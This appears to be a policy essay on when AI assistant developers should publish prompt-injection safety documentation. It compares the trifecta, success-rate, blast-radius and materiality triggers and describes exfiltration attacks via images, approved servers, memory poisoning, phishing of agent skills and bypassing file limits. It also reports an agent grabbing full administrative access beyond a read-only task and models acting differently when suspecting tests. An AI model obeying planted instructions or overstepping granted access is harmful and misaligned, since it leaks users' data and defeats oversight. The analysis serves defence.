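Safeguards outside the model can affect whether an attack succeeds more than the model does. Lan and colleagues tried several defences against a version of their attack that otherwise succeeded every time. Telling the agent never to obey web content reduced the success rate to 66.7%, and tagging the content as untrusted made no difference. A list of approved sites reduced the rate to zero by blocking the hijacked agent, which still tried to send the key in every run. This result overstates how well approved lists work, because Lan and colleagues had picked an attacker's address that was clearly not on theirs.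 They acknowledge that attackers can route data through approved sites, as in the Microsoft 365 Copilot leak.

A safeguard with a different purpose can also change the attack success rate. In the coding test with the original attacker, the cybersecurity classifier blocked so many requests to Fable 5.1 that Opus 4.8 answered 95% of those that got a valid response. None of the attacks worked on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so all the successful attacks behind its 9.26% rate were on Opus 4.8. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% in early testing. Fable 5.2 could get a lower attack success rate on the same test without being any harder to fool, because fewer requests would go to Opus 4.8.

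Help Net Security also reports that Fable 5.2 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5.2, more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, the measured attack success rates will be too low, though it's unclear whether this affects prompt injection tests.

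Comparisons between companies are harder still. VentureBeat compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta publish about prompt injection and noted where their methods differ. Meta, for example, reports that two of its filters together cut attack success from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks. Those rates measure how well the filters work on the benchmark, not how often an attack on a Meta product would succeed.

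### Testing before anyone knows whether documentation is due

Suppose a small company builds an inbox assistant on Opus 5 and wants to know whether it must publish safety documentation. It could find out in an afternoon under a capability-combination test, but a trigger based on attack success rates would require it to first test the assistant with the assistant's own tools, settings and safeguards.

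To show with 95% confidence that attacks succeed less than 1% of the time, the company needs about 300 independent attempts with no successes. For a limit of 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. Repeating a few scenarios many times isn't enough, so the company has to write many different ones or pay a firm like Trajectory Labs to write them. To account for adaptive attacks, it also has to let the attackers practise on the finished product. A success rate counts every success equally, so the company must also decide whether a leaked calendar entry should count the same as an emptied bank account.

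The company learns whether it has to publish anything only after it has done this testing. If the attack success rate is over the limit, most of the documentation already exists, because the results and the description of the tests are the hard part. If the rate is under the limit, the company may keep the results to itself, but it avoids only the work of writing them up. Outsiders also can't tell a product with a low rate from one that nobody tested, because they see no document for either.

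A rule could require every developer to publish its attack success rate, and a longer document only if the rate is high. This would remove the secrecy, but readers can't interpret a rate without knowing the number of attempts, the source of the attacks and which safeguards were on. Those details are themselves safety documentation, so every developer would have to publish it regardless of its rate.

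An independent body could run the tests instead. Gray Swan already tests models from several companies on a shared benchmark, with two government institutes as partners. But the large developers release a few dozen models a year at most, while the trigger would apply to every new feature of every assistant built on them. The tester would also need access to each product before launch and would have to keep its scenarios secret so developers couldn't train against them.

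If documentation were required only when attacks succeeded more than 5% of the time within 15 attempts, Anthropic would not have had to document prompt injection for Opus 5 in July, when the measured rate was 2.0%. Readers in September would then have had no earlier figures to compare with the new ones.

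## What existing rules use as a trigger, and what a flag costs

How much over-flagging matters depends on what a flag obliges the developer to do. In the invented set of 30 assistants, the test flagged 28, of which three had a serious flaw, so developers would write about nine documents (28 ÷ 3) to get one useful one. If each document takes four hours, that is about 37 hours of work per useful document, which seems reasonable for a warning about a serious flaw. If each takes 200 hours, the total is almost 1,900, and developers would have a good case for a narrower trigger.

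A European code of practice, a California law and an OpenAI policy already govern when large developers document a change to a model. Each uses a materiality trigger, or something close to one, rather than a list of capabilities. Under such a trigger, somebody judges whether a change is significant enough to undermine the existing risk assessment.

### Three materiality triggers

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. A developer that signs up gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report on each such model. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined".

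The Code's examples of such grounds include access to additional tools and changes in how the model is built into AI systems. A new tool counts only if the change is material and weakens the case for accepting the risks. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change.

The trigger also applies between launches. Another ground is a development that makes earlier tests less valid. The stronger attacker that Anthropic used on Opus 5 in September would be one example if prompt injection were among the risks that the Model Report had to cover.

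The developer first judges whether an update is needed, and its wording may differ from the Code's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with the Code and with Californian law. Its examples of grounds for an update include further training and riskier integrations but not additional tools, though it doesn't rule tools out. A difference in the six-monthly updates could matter more. The Code waives these if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (what its surroundings let it do) haven't changed, while OpenAI's version mentions only capabilities. If a model gained access to mailboxes without becoming more capable, OpenAI could therefore skip the update under its own wording, but probably not under the Code's.

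California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it first releases a frontier model, and again when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of one (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. National Law Review lists the report among the duties already in effect. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that describes how they decide when a model is modified enough to need a new report, so they write the test they apply. OpenAI presents its Frontier Governance Framework as the document the law requires, but the framework doesn't define "substantially modified". In the closest passage, OpenAI says it may run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have materially changed.

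SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if a definition covers them, whether it is simple to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Defenders of a capability-combination test could argue that it meets all three criteria. Outsiders would have difficulty verifying whether a model has been "substantially modified", but that term isn't among the definitions the department has to review.

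OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most severe risks, applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards don't address. One example is a change in deployment conditions, such as "significant new features", that makes existing reports "no longer reasonably applicable". In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the framework applies. OpenAI promises to publish its findings for "major deployments".

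That text dates from April 2025 and appears to be the latest published version. In May 2026, when OpenAI announced the newer compliance document, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In August, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called this a rewrite. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the announcement of the 2025 version. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new safety reviews at each stage from training to release.

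| | EU Code | SB 53 | Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers documentation | A change that materially undermines the case for accepting the risks | A new or substantially modified frontier model | A deployment that may reach a dangerous capability level not covered by existing safeguards |
| Do new tools or data access count? | Possibly, since tools are a listed example | Only if the developer's own test includes them | Possibly, as a significant new feature |
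| Who decides | The developer, which reports to the AI Office | The developer | The Safety Advisory Group, in unclear cases |
| Which risks | Systemic risks | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |

### Connecting an existing model to a mailbox

If OpenAI connected an existing model to its users' mailboxes and let it send replies, that would complete the trifecta, but probably none of the three rules would require a document. The change probably wouldn't trigger SB 53 because the model itself would be the same. Under the Code, the new tools would matter only if they weakened the case that systemic risks are acceptable. OpenAI groups these risks into large-scale cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The Preparedness Framework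 sets an even higher threshold for severity.

SB 53 could in principle cover prompt injection, because it includes cyberattacks and thefts that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and its definition of property includes intangible property. The obstacle is the size of the losses. The $47,000 in cryptocurrency that an attacker persuaded an agent to transfer was a serious loss for one victim, but a single incident would have to include more than 21,000 such losses to pass SB 53's $1 billion threshold. It would take over four million to reach $200 billion, the low end of OpenAI's "hundreds of billions". One malicious email sent to enough inboxes might conceivably cause $1 billion in losses, but the leaks that researchers demonstrated from Microsoft 365 Copilot and Claude Cowork came nowhere near that.

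The two sets of public rules also apply only to the company that makes the model. A small firm that builds an inbox assistant on Opus 5 hasn't trained a frontier model, so SB 53 places no duty on it. The Code's safety chapter applies to model developers and not to AI systems, although those developers should consider how other software may foreseeably use their models.

None of this makes the existing rules bad. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. A company may also publish more than its policy requires. OpenAI, for example, has released findings for Operator and its deep research tool, both products built on its models, and a system card for ChatGPT Agent. But legislators' use of materiality for catastrophic risks is weak evidence that it would suit a feature that might leak someone's mail.

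A developer could apply the same idea with a much lower threshold, updating its documentation whenever a change undermines what it last told the public about prompt injection. Unlike either version of the capability-combination test, this rule would both exempt the button that sorts Email-Bot's mail by date and cover the ability to pay invoices.

A materiality trigger, though, needs an existing assessment to compare the change with. The AI Agent Index found agent-specific system cards for only four of its 30 agents. For most of the others, it would be hard to say what a new feature had undermined. Even when an assessment exists, the developer is judging whether its own assurances still hold. An outsider can see that an assistant now pays invoices, but not whether the developer's internal case for accepting the risk has changed.

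### Two European screens with a way out

European law has two precedents for a broad first test whose result a company can rebut in writing. They help answer the objection that broad tests flag too many systems, because a company flagged needlessly can write an explanation instead of completing a full assessment.

The first comes from data protection. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must assess the impact of any handling of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk. EU guidance from 2017 lists nine criteria for recognising such cases:

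- evaluating or scoring people;
- automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects;
- systematic monitoring;
- sensitive or highly personal data;
- large scale;
- matching or combining datasets;
- data about vulnerable people;
- innovative technology;
- processing that prevents people from exercising a right or using a service.

An organisation that meets two of these criteria should normally carry out an impact assessment, though meeting one can be enough. If it meets two but considers the risk low, it should document why.

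This test is far less selective than the trifecta. Nine yes-or-no answers can form 2⁹ = 512 patterns, and all but ten contain at least two yeses, whereas the trifecta flags one pattern out of eight. These proportions aren't flag rates, because the patterns aren't equally likely. But a popular inbox assistant would easily meet two criteria, because mail is highly personal and an assistant that acts on it is still fairly new technology. It probably also meets a third, large scale.

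The European guidance therefore accepts something close to the over-flagging that critics object to in the trifecta. It can do so partly because meeting two criteria creates only a presumption that an assessment is needed, and partly because the GDPR doesn't require organisations to publish their assessments. A company has less reason to worry about embarrassment when an assessment stays in its own files, and outsiders don't have to read it. This makes the guidance a weaker precedent for safety documentation, which has to be public.

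Article 6 of the AI Act is a closer match. The Act lists sensitive uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and presumes that a system for one of them is high-risk. In the version adopted in 2024, before the amendments of 2026, a provider could rebut the presumption if the system posed no significant risk, for instance because it performed only a narrow procedural task or prepared material for a human assessment. A listed system that profiled people always counted as high-risk. A provider that rebutted the presumption had to document its reasoning before putting the system on the market, show that documentation to the authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The registration requirement makes this the closer precedent for a short public record.

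Article 6 starts with a system's purpose, so it covers different cases from the trifecta. The recruiting tool, which the trifecta can miss, would be on the list, and it could hardly qualify for the exemption, since scoring applicants is a form of profiling. Email-Bot has the full trifecta but no listed purpose, so the Act's list would not cover it.

Both precedents leave the first decision to the company whose product is at issue. The company still has an incentive to find the risk low, but it must write down its reasons, and an authority can later examine them.

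### A short record before a full report

These precedents suggest a two-stage position, which is a reconstruction and not a proposal by Willison, Meta or the drafters of any of these rules:

1. Before releasing a feature, the developer applies a capability-combination test to the assistant with the feature switched on.
2. If the test flags the assistant, the developer publishes a short record. This states what private data the assistant can reach, who can write the content it reads, where it can send information, which safeguards are on by default, and what the feature changes.
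3. The developer then considers graded factors: the assistant's exposure, its attack success rates if anyone has measured them, and its blast radius, meaning the most damage it could do if hijacked or mistaken.
4. If these are high enough, it owes a full report with tests and results. If they aren't, it adds its reasons to the short record.

Parts of this already exist. The Code has developers run lighter evaluations at chosen points, which they may define by user access or affordances, and then a full assessment if the results warrant one. It also lets a developer acting in good faith give the AI Office an interim Model Report and send the full one up to 15 business days later. SB 53 also has a shorter and a longer report, but assigns them by the developer's size. A California State Assembly analysis describes the version for frontier developers with revenue under $500 million as "less stringent".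 Size would be a poor guide for assistants, since a small company's agent may have the same access to a mailbox as a large company's.

The short Californian report can also leave out how an assistant could leak data. AGORA's copy of the law lists seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses, and any restrictions on use. If a developer connected its assistant to mailboxes in a new release, most of these would stay the same, and none requires the developer to say where the assistant can send what it reads. The trifecta is better suited to showing this risk because its three capabilities tell a reader how data could get out.

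Two stages save effort only if the second decision is cheap. Suppose a short record takes four hours and a full report 200, of which 160 go on testing. If all 28 flagged assistants need a full report, developers spend 5,600 hours. If a review of each assistant's design is enough to pick out six that need one, they spend

28 × 4 + 6 × 200 = 1,312

hours, a saving of 77%. But if nobody can decide without measuring attack success rates, every assistant has to go through the testing first. Only the writing is then optional:

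28 × (4 + 160) + 6 × 40 = 4,832

hours, a saving of 14%. All these hours are invented, but the second stage should clearly rely mainly on what the developer knows from the design, such as who can write to the assistant and whether it can move money. Attack results that already exist can inform the decision without every developer having to commission new ones.

A process that takes fewer hours may also miss more. If the first stage catches 90% of the features that deserve a full report and the second picks out 80% of those, the two together catch 72%. Features missed in the first stage never reach the second, which is a reason to start with the Rule of Two's broader list and give no credit for supervision. An assistant that can wipe a shared folder would then get a record even though it can't send anything out. Each extra flag takes four hours in this example, so the broader list is much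 easier to defend here than as a trigger for full reports.

Among prominent agents, a one-line rule covering every general-purpose assistant would select almost the same products as the combination test. The test is more useful for deciding what the safety documentation should contain. It also exempts makers of translation tools and museum chatbots from writing this documentation, which may matter more in a law that covers every kind of assistant.

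### Staff time and launch delays

A flag's burden depends on how much work each extra document takes, which should fall after the first. The Code says developers needn't repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate, and it requires a log of what changed with each update. Under that approach, the date-sorting button would add one line to Email-Bot's record. OpenAI similarly expects most deployments to need few new safeguards or stress tests, because it can reuse earlier ones. The first record for a product will take longer, especially at a company that has never listed every way its assistant can send data out. But the company needs that list anyway to secure the product.

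Figures for related safety work don't measure the cost of documentation. The Code's introduction says that assessing and reducing systemic risk merits "significant investment of time and resources", but gives no amount. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models added roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models being monitored. That estimate covers the monitoring itself and would be much the same if OpenAI published nothing about it.

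The evidence on delay has the same problem. In November OpenAI acknowledged that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". These include safety cases and stronger evidence, throughout training, that models behave as intended. Some of that work ends up in documents, but OpenAI didn't separate the time spent writing from the time spent on research and testing. Its statement also concerns whole models, which take far more preparation to release than a new button in an email assistant.

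A rule can limit the delay by requiring only the short record at launch. The Code's grace period of 15 business days is one way to do this, although it covers the delivery of the report and not the risk assessment behind it. For an assistant that can pay invoices, a full report three weeks after launch might come too late for the first victims. From the short record, they could at least have learned that the assistant reads mail from strangers and can move money. If the second stage finds a high risk, the developer may have good reason to wait, but the delay would then be for safety rather than paperwork.

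### Boilerplate and readers' attention

A developer that has to produce many documents will be tempted to reuse text. Much of OpenAI's explainer on prompt injection, for example, would fit most assistants that read email. A public record could be just as generic if the rule required only "risks and mitigations". Specific questions make generic answers harder to give. For example, a developer can't answer "Can the assistant load an image from an address that a stranger supplied?" with a general commitment to security, and a security researcher can check the answer.

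A law that required short records would also need its own penalty for false or misleading answers. Otherwise, developers could give optimistic answers to stay below the threshold for a full report. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but that prohibition usually wouldn't cover a misleading claim about a leak from one person's inbox.

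It is harder to judge whether readers stop paying attention. The nearest evidence is Anthropic's study of permission requests, in which testers refused fewer requests as a session went on. But those requests interrupted testers who were trying to finish a coding task, whereas people can use an assistant without clicking through a launch note. The study also measured what people approved, not what they read or understood, so we can't tell from it how many safety documents the public would tolerate.

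The effect probably differs between readers. An office worker who gets a notice with every update will soon ignore them all, including the one about invoices. A journalist or security researcher looks up one product at a time, so 27 other records would hardly affect them, but they could miss an important change on page 40 of a document that is otherwise identical to the last one. To serve both groups, developers could keep the short records in a searchable public list and notify users only when an update gives the assistant new data, a new way to send data out or a new power to act.

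Before a documentation rule becomes law, developers could log the hours they spend on each record, separately from testing. Researchers could then send one group of users a notice for every flagged update and another group only the notices about new access or powers, and ask both groups what their assistant can do. If the first group knew less, over-flagging would harm users' understanding in a way that no saving in staff time could offset.

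## Eight feature changes under each test

The eight launches below are invented so that all the tests can be compared on the same products. They involve a chat assistant, an email assistant and two browser agents. The numbers in parentheses are steps on the two exposure scales, which run from 0 to 3. An attack succeeds if the assistant follows a planted instruction, whether by taking an action or by writing something, and the success rate is the share of single attempts that succeed.

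One test is new here. It flags an assistant when its blast radius, the most damage it could do if hijacked or mistaken, reaches a set step on a scale. Like the other alternatives to the yes-or-no test, it is a reconstruction. The scale is illustrative:

- 0: a wrong answer, or spam that doesn't carry the user's name;
- 1: a few personal facts leak, or a draft misleads the user;
- 2: the contents of an account leak, or other people get messages in the user's name;
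- 3: the user loses money.

| Launch | Private data | Who can write what it reads | Where it can send information | Attack success rate | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Web search in a chat assistant | None stored | Anyone on the web (3) | Pages from a search engine (2) | 2% | 0 |
| 2. Memory in the same assistant | Facts from past chats | Anyone on the web (3) | Pages from a search engine (2) | 2% | 1 |
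| 3. Email assistant that reads and drafts | The mailbox | Anyone with the user's address (2) | Nowhere (0) | 4% | 1 |
| 4. The same assistant can send | The mailbox | Anyone with the user's address (2) | Any address (3) | 4% | 2 |
| 5. Sending to approved recipients only | The mailbox | Anyone with the user's address (2) | Approved recipients (1) | 1% | 2 |
| 6. Browser agent in logged-in accounts | Mail, files, shopping accounts | Anyone on the web (3) | Any address (3) | 8% | 2 |
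| 7. Browser agent in an empty sandbox | Only what the user types | Anyone on the web (3) | Any address (3) | 8% | 0 |
| 8. Payments for the agent in 6 | As in 6, plus a bank card | Anyone on the web (3) | Any address (3) | 8% | 3 |

The drafting assistant shows plain text, which can't load images, and its user sends the email from another program. The logged-in browser agent can't open checkout or banking pages until it gets the payments feature.

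### The verdicts

The state test flags any assistant that has the full trifecta once the feature is on. Any outbound channel counts, even if it is supervised or restricted to an approved list. The change test flags only the launch that completes the trifecta. The exposure test multiplies the two steps and flags an assistant that holds private data if the product is 4 or more. The limits are 5% for the success rate and step 2 for blast radius. Under the two-stage rule, any assistant the state test flags gets a short record, plus a full report if it also passes the limits for exposure and blast radius.

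| Launch | State test | Change test | Exposure | Success rate | Blast radius | Two-stage rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Web search | No | No | No | No | No | Nothing |
| 2. Memory | Yes | Yes | Yes (6) | No | No | Short record |
| 3. Drafting | No | No | No (0) | No | No | Nothing |
| 4. Sending | Yes | Yes | Yes (6) | No | Yes | Full report |
| 5. Approved recipients | Yes, read strictly | No | No (2) | No | Yes | Short record |
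| 6. Logged-in browser | Yes | Yes | Yes (9) | Yes | Yes | Full report |
| 7. Empty sandbox | No | No | No | Yes | No | Nothing |
| 8. Payments | Yes | No | Yes (9) | Yes | Yes | Full report |

Web search, drafting and the logged-in browser each get the same result under every test. Meta's Rule of Two would flag the same launches as the trifecta if the evaluator read [C] just as strictly. It would also flag drafting if saving a draft counts as changing state. Meta reads [C] more leniently, which affects the result for approved recipients.

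The success-rate test gives the oddest results. It flags the empty sandbox, where a hijacked agent has almost nothing to steal, and exempts the assistant that can email the contents of an inbox to a stranger. The sandbox still carries some risk, because a user who asks about a rare disease has told the agent something private. Meta allows for this in its research assistant, which limits private information "beyond the initial prompt" and tells the user how the agent might share data. The exposure test would also wrongly flag the sandbox if it left out private data, since the sandbox scores 3 × 3 = 9.

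### From drafting to sending, and from search to memory

*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) describes an example that closely matches the step from drafting to sending. A skill is an add-on of instructions and code that a user installs in an agent. In the example, a phishing email asked the agent to collect audit-related mail and send it to the attacker using a particular email-sending skill. The user had told the agent to handle what was needed. The agent took this as permission, and the data reached the attacker. When the researchers removed the sending skill but kept the same prompt and phishing email, the attack failed.

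This is a single demonstration, and the attacker knew which skills the user had installed. But it supports treating the two launches differently, which the success-rate test does not do. A user who sends a draft without reading it could also be considered an outbound channel. The state test does not count this because the assistant has no tool for sending, but there would be an outbound channel if the draft window loaded images.

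Memory gives an assistant a little private data that an attacker could steal. Willison describes ordinary Claude chat as having the trifecta because it remembers past conversations and can open web pages. Ayush Paul's attack exploited these two features. On his website, he told Claude to log in by finding its user's profile through a series of links. Each link that Claude followed gave the site another letter of the user's name.

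A short record seems suited to a launch like this, since the leak is real but involves only a few facts. Memory also makes the success rate less reliable. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia describes attackers planting a false fact that the assistant recalls weeks later. A test that stops at the end of the session would count such an attack as a failure. Kasabji adds that so far mainly researchers have demonstrated the technique.

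### Approved recipients

Limiting the email assistant to approved recipients makes it safer, but the strict state test still flags it. An evaluator who reads "outbound channel" leniently would not flag it, and neither would Meta, which counts sending only to trusted recipients as removing property [C].

The strict reading is better supported, because data could leak even through the user's own address, which would seem to be the safest recipient to approve. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its user without asking. Willison explains that this leaked data because the email could contain an image from an outside site, so opening it sent a request to the attacker. Claude Cowork's approved list included Anthropic's own servers, so an attacker could supply a key to their own Anthropic account and have the agent upload the user's files there.

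The launch risks more than data theft. In OpenAI's test, Atlas sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive, who would be on most employees' approved lists, so the blast-radius test also flags the launch.

The change test doesn't flag it on either reading, since the assistant could already write to anyone. But if the developer had gone straight from drafting messages to sending them to approved recipients, the strict change test would have flagged the same product. A developer could change the result by releasing features in a different order.

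### Payments

Adding payments increases the potential harm from an attack more than any other launch, but the change test doesn't flag it because the browser agent already had the full trifecta. Suppose 1,000 users each encounter one attack. At an 8% success rate, 80 attacks succeed both before and after the launch. If a successful attack costs the user $20 on average before the launch and $500 after it, the total expected loss rises from $1,600 to $40,000.

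The state, exposure and success-rate tests flag the payments feature for reasons unrelated to payments, and would also flag a new colour scheme for the same agent. The blast-radius test had also flagged the agent before it could make payments. Only a rule triggered by a rise, here from step 2 to step 3, responds to the new ability to make payments. The two-stage rule captures it through the short record, which must state what the feature changes.

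Asking users to confirm each payment, as Meta's travel assistant does, would reduce the expected loss only to the extent that they read what they confirm.

### Changing one rate and one threshold

The 8% rate for the browser agents comes from Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser, in which an adaptive attacker made 100 attempts in each test environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

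With a success rate of 1.4% instead of 8%, all three browser launches fall below the 5% limit, so the success-rate test flags nothing. No other column changes. Neither the success-rate test nor the change test would flag payments, even though the expected loss would be 14 × $500 = $7,000, more than four times the loss at 8% without payments.

Whether successes are counted by attempt or by scenario matters as much as the safeguards. In Anthropic's July browser test of Opus 5 without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios, or 8.5%. The model would therefore be under a 5% limit if it applied to attempts, but over it if it applied to scenarios.

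The blast-radius test is also sensitive to its threshold. If the threshold rises from step 2 to step 3, the test flags only payments. Under the two-stage rule, sending and the logged-in browser would then need only a short record instead of a full report. With the earlier invented figures of four hours for a record and 200 for a report, the work for all eight launches would fall from 620 hours to 220. The exposure test is less sensitive, since any limit from 3 to 6 gives the same verdicts, but a limit of 7 would exempt memory and sending.

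The state test uses no rates or numerical thresholds, so none of this affects it. Its weakness is that the result depends on how the evaluator defines an outbound channel. A lenient evaluator would not flag approved recipients, and perhaps not memory either, because the chat assistant can open only pages that a search engine returned. Under any reasonable definition, the test still flags sending, the logged-in browser and payments.

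People who disagree about these settings usually disagree about something more basic. Four of these underlying disagreements come up repeatedly, and evidence could change people's minds on each.

### Whether the combination still predicts harm

If models resist prompt injection well enough, having all three capabilities may be weak evidence that an assistant will do harm. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) give this view some support in *When Safe Skills Collide*. They took 651 skills from a public registry, none of which had a forbidden combination of capabilities on its own, and checked every pair. Their scan flagged 22.25% of the pairs, for example because one skill could read files and the other could send data over the network. A person then reviewed 200 of the hits with the help of two AI models. About 18% were real risks, weighted by how common each combination was.

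The team also asked models directly to download and run a suspicious file. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried in all 39 trials, Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control experiment, compliance was highest with no skills installed. The model determined whether an agent tried what its combination of capabilities allowed. However, a model that refuses open requests like these might still follow a planted instruction.

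Attacks on agents have continued. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that within ten days four research teams had broken agents in four different ways, including by poisoning memory.

The combination test would be in doubt if assistants with the full trifecta, running on the most resistant models, went several years with almost no thefts, even from people worth targeting. If thefts continued on those models in their default settings and stopped when developers removed a capability, that would suggest better models have not made the test obsolete. Willison expected coding agents to suffer a security disaster in 2026 comparable to the loss of the Challenger space shuttle, though he wrote in August that he would dearly like to be wrong. One year with few thefts would be weak evidence against the test, because a rare but enormous theft could still happen the following year.

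### Whether measured rates survive new attackers

The thousands of attacks that developers sometimes say an agent withstood may be variations on a few tricks. Help Net Security reports that the researchers from Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH retrained a small model on attacks from two automated tools, one of which had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. Unfamiliar attacks hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in up to 19 of 40 hard tasks, compared with 11 for the model trained on the smaller one. Training on the larger collection gave worse results in three of the team's four experiments. The researchers suspect that the more productive tool had mostly reworded the same few attacks.

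Apollo Research's work on auto mode is more encouraging. After Anthropic had strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Some of the improvement carried over to new attacks, although the same firm wrote both sets, in a project that lasted two weeks. Real attackers will have more time, and *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are already developing tools for such attacks.

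A better study would keep a dozen products unchanged from launch and have new attackers test them after six and twelve months. The products should stay unchanged because the rise in Opus 5's rates between July and September came partly from changes to the product being tested. The attackers should also report how many different techniques worked, since many successes may come from the same one. If most of the products stayed under the limit, sceptics of the success-rate test should accept a low rate at launch as grounds for an exemption. If most went over it, the test's supporters should accept that any exemption has to expire.

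### Whether developers can know the blast radius before launch

Developers can know it fairly well when software outside the model enforces a limit. If a bank card is capped at $200, a hijacked agent can't spend more than that with it. Willison similarly recommends giving coding agents credentials that work only on non-production accounts with strict spending limits.

Limits that depend on the agent's cooperation are less reliable. Google's Antigravity refused by default to open files that a project had marked as off limits, but in an attack that PromptArmor demonstrated, the model read one by running an ordinary system command. An agent can also exceed its task without an attacker. Anthropic reports that when one of its employees asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and auto mode blocked the attempt.

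Users make the estimate harder by adding tools. The 651 skills that Wang and colleagues studied form 211,575 pairs and more than 45 million sets of three, too many for any developer to review in advance. Software could instead check each combination when a user creates it. Wang and colleagues built a checker that takes less than a millisecond per installation, and Meta suggests tools could declare which of its three properties they have. Either method would show that an agent can reach private data and send it out, but not whether the data is a shopping list or a medical record.

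Developers could settle much of this dispute by writing down the worst case before launch and paying outsiders to try to exceed it. If the outsiders rarely succeed, sceptics should change their minds, at least about products with enforced caps. If they often succeed, or if later incidents exceed the written estimate, supporters of a blast-radius trigger should stop relying on the developer's own figure. The answer may well differ by type of harm, since a cap limits an agent's financial losses but not the embarrassment one email can cause.

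### Whether more documents inform readers or tire them

Anthropic's Boris Cherny considered resistance to prompt injection the most exciting thing about Opus 5, but he called the result "a bit buried in the system card" (quoted in Willison, 2026, with a pointer to page 73). VentureBeat counted 244 pages in the card for the previous version, Opus 4.8. Few users will read that much before they connect a mailbox to an assistant.

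People who would never open a system card may not need to. Within days of Cherny's remark, Schneier had copied the key paragraph onto his blog, where they could read it. One attentive expert can inform many others, as long as the document exists.

Most of the evidence for fatigue still comes from interruptions, and a document on a website doesn't interrupt users. For example, according to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or told the tool to stop asking before it runs system commands.

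The experiment that gives two groups of users different numbers of notices would test whether more notices reduce ordinary readers' understanding. If the group with more notices understood less about what its assistant can do, people who want more documents should drop that demand. Experts need a separate trial. Researchers could give one group of security specialists an hour with 30 short records, one of which describes a new power to make payments, and give a second group only five records, including that one. If both groups found the payment record equally often, people who worry about too many documents should object only to user notices, not to the public list.
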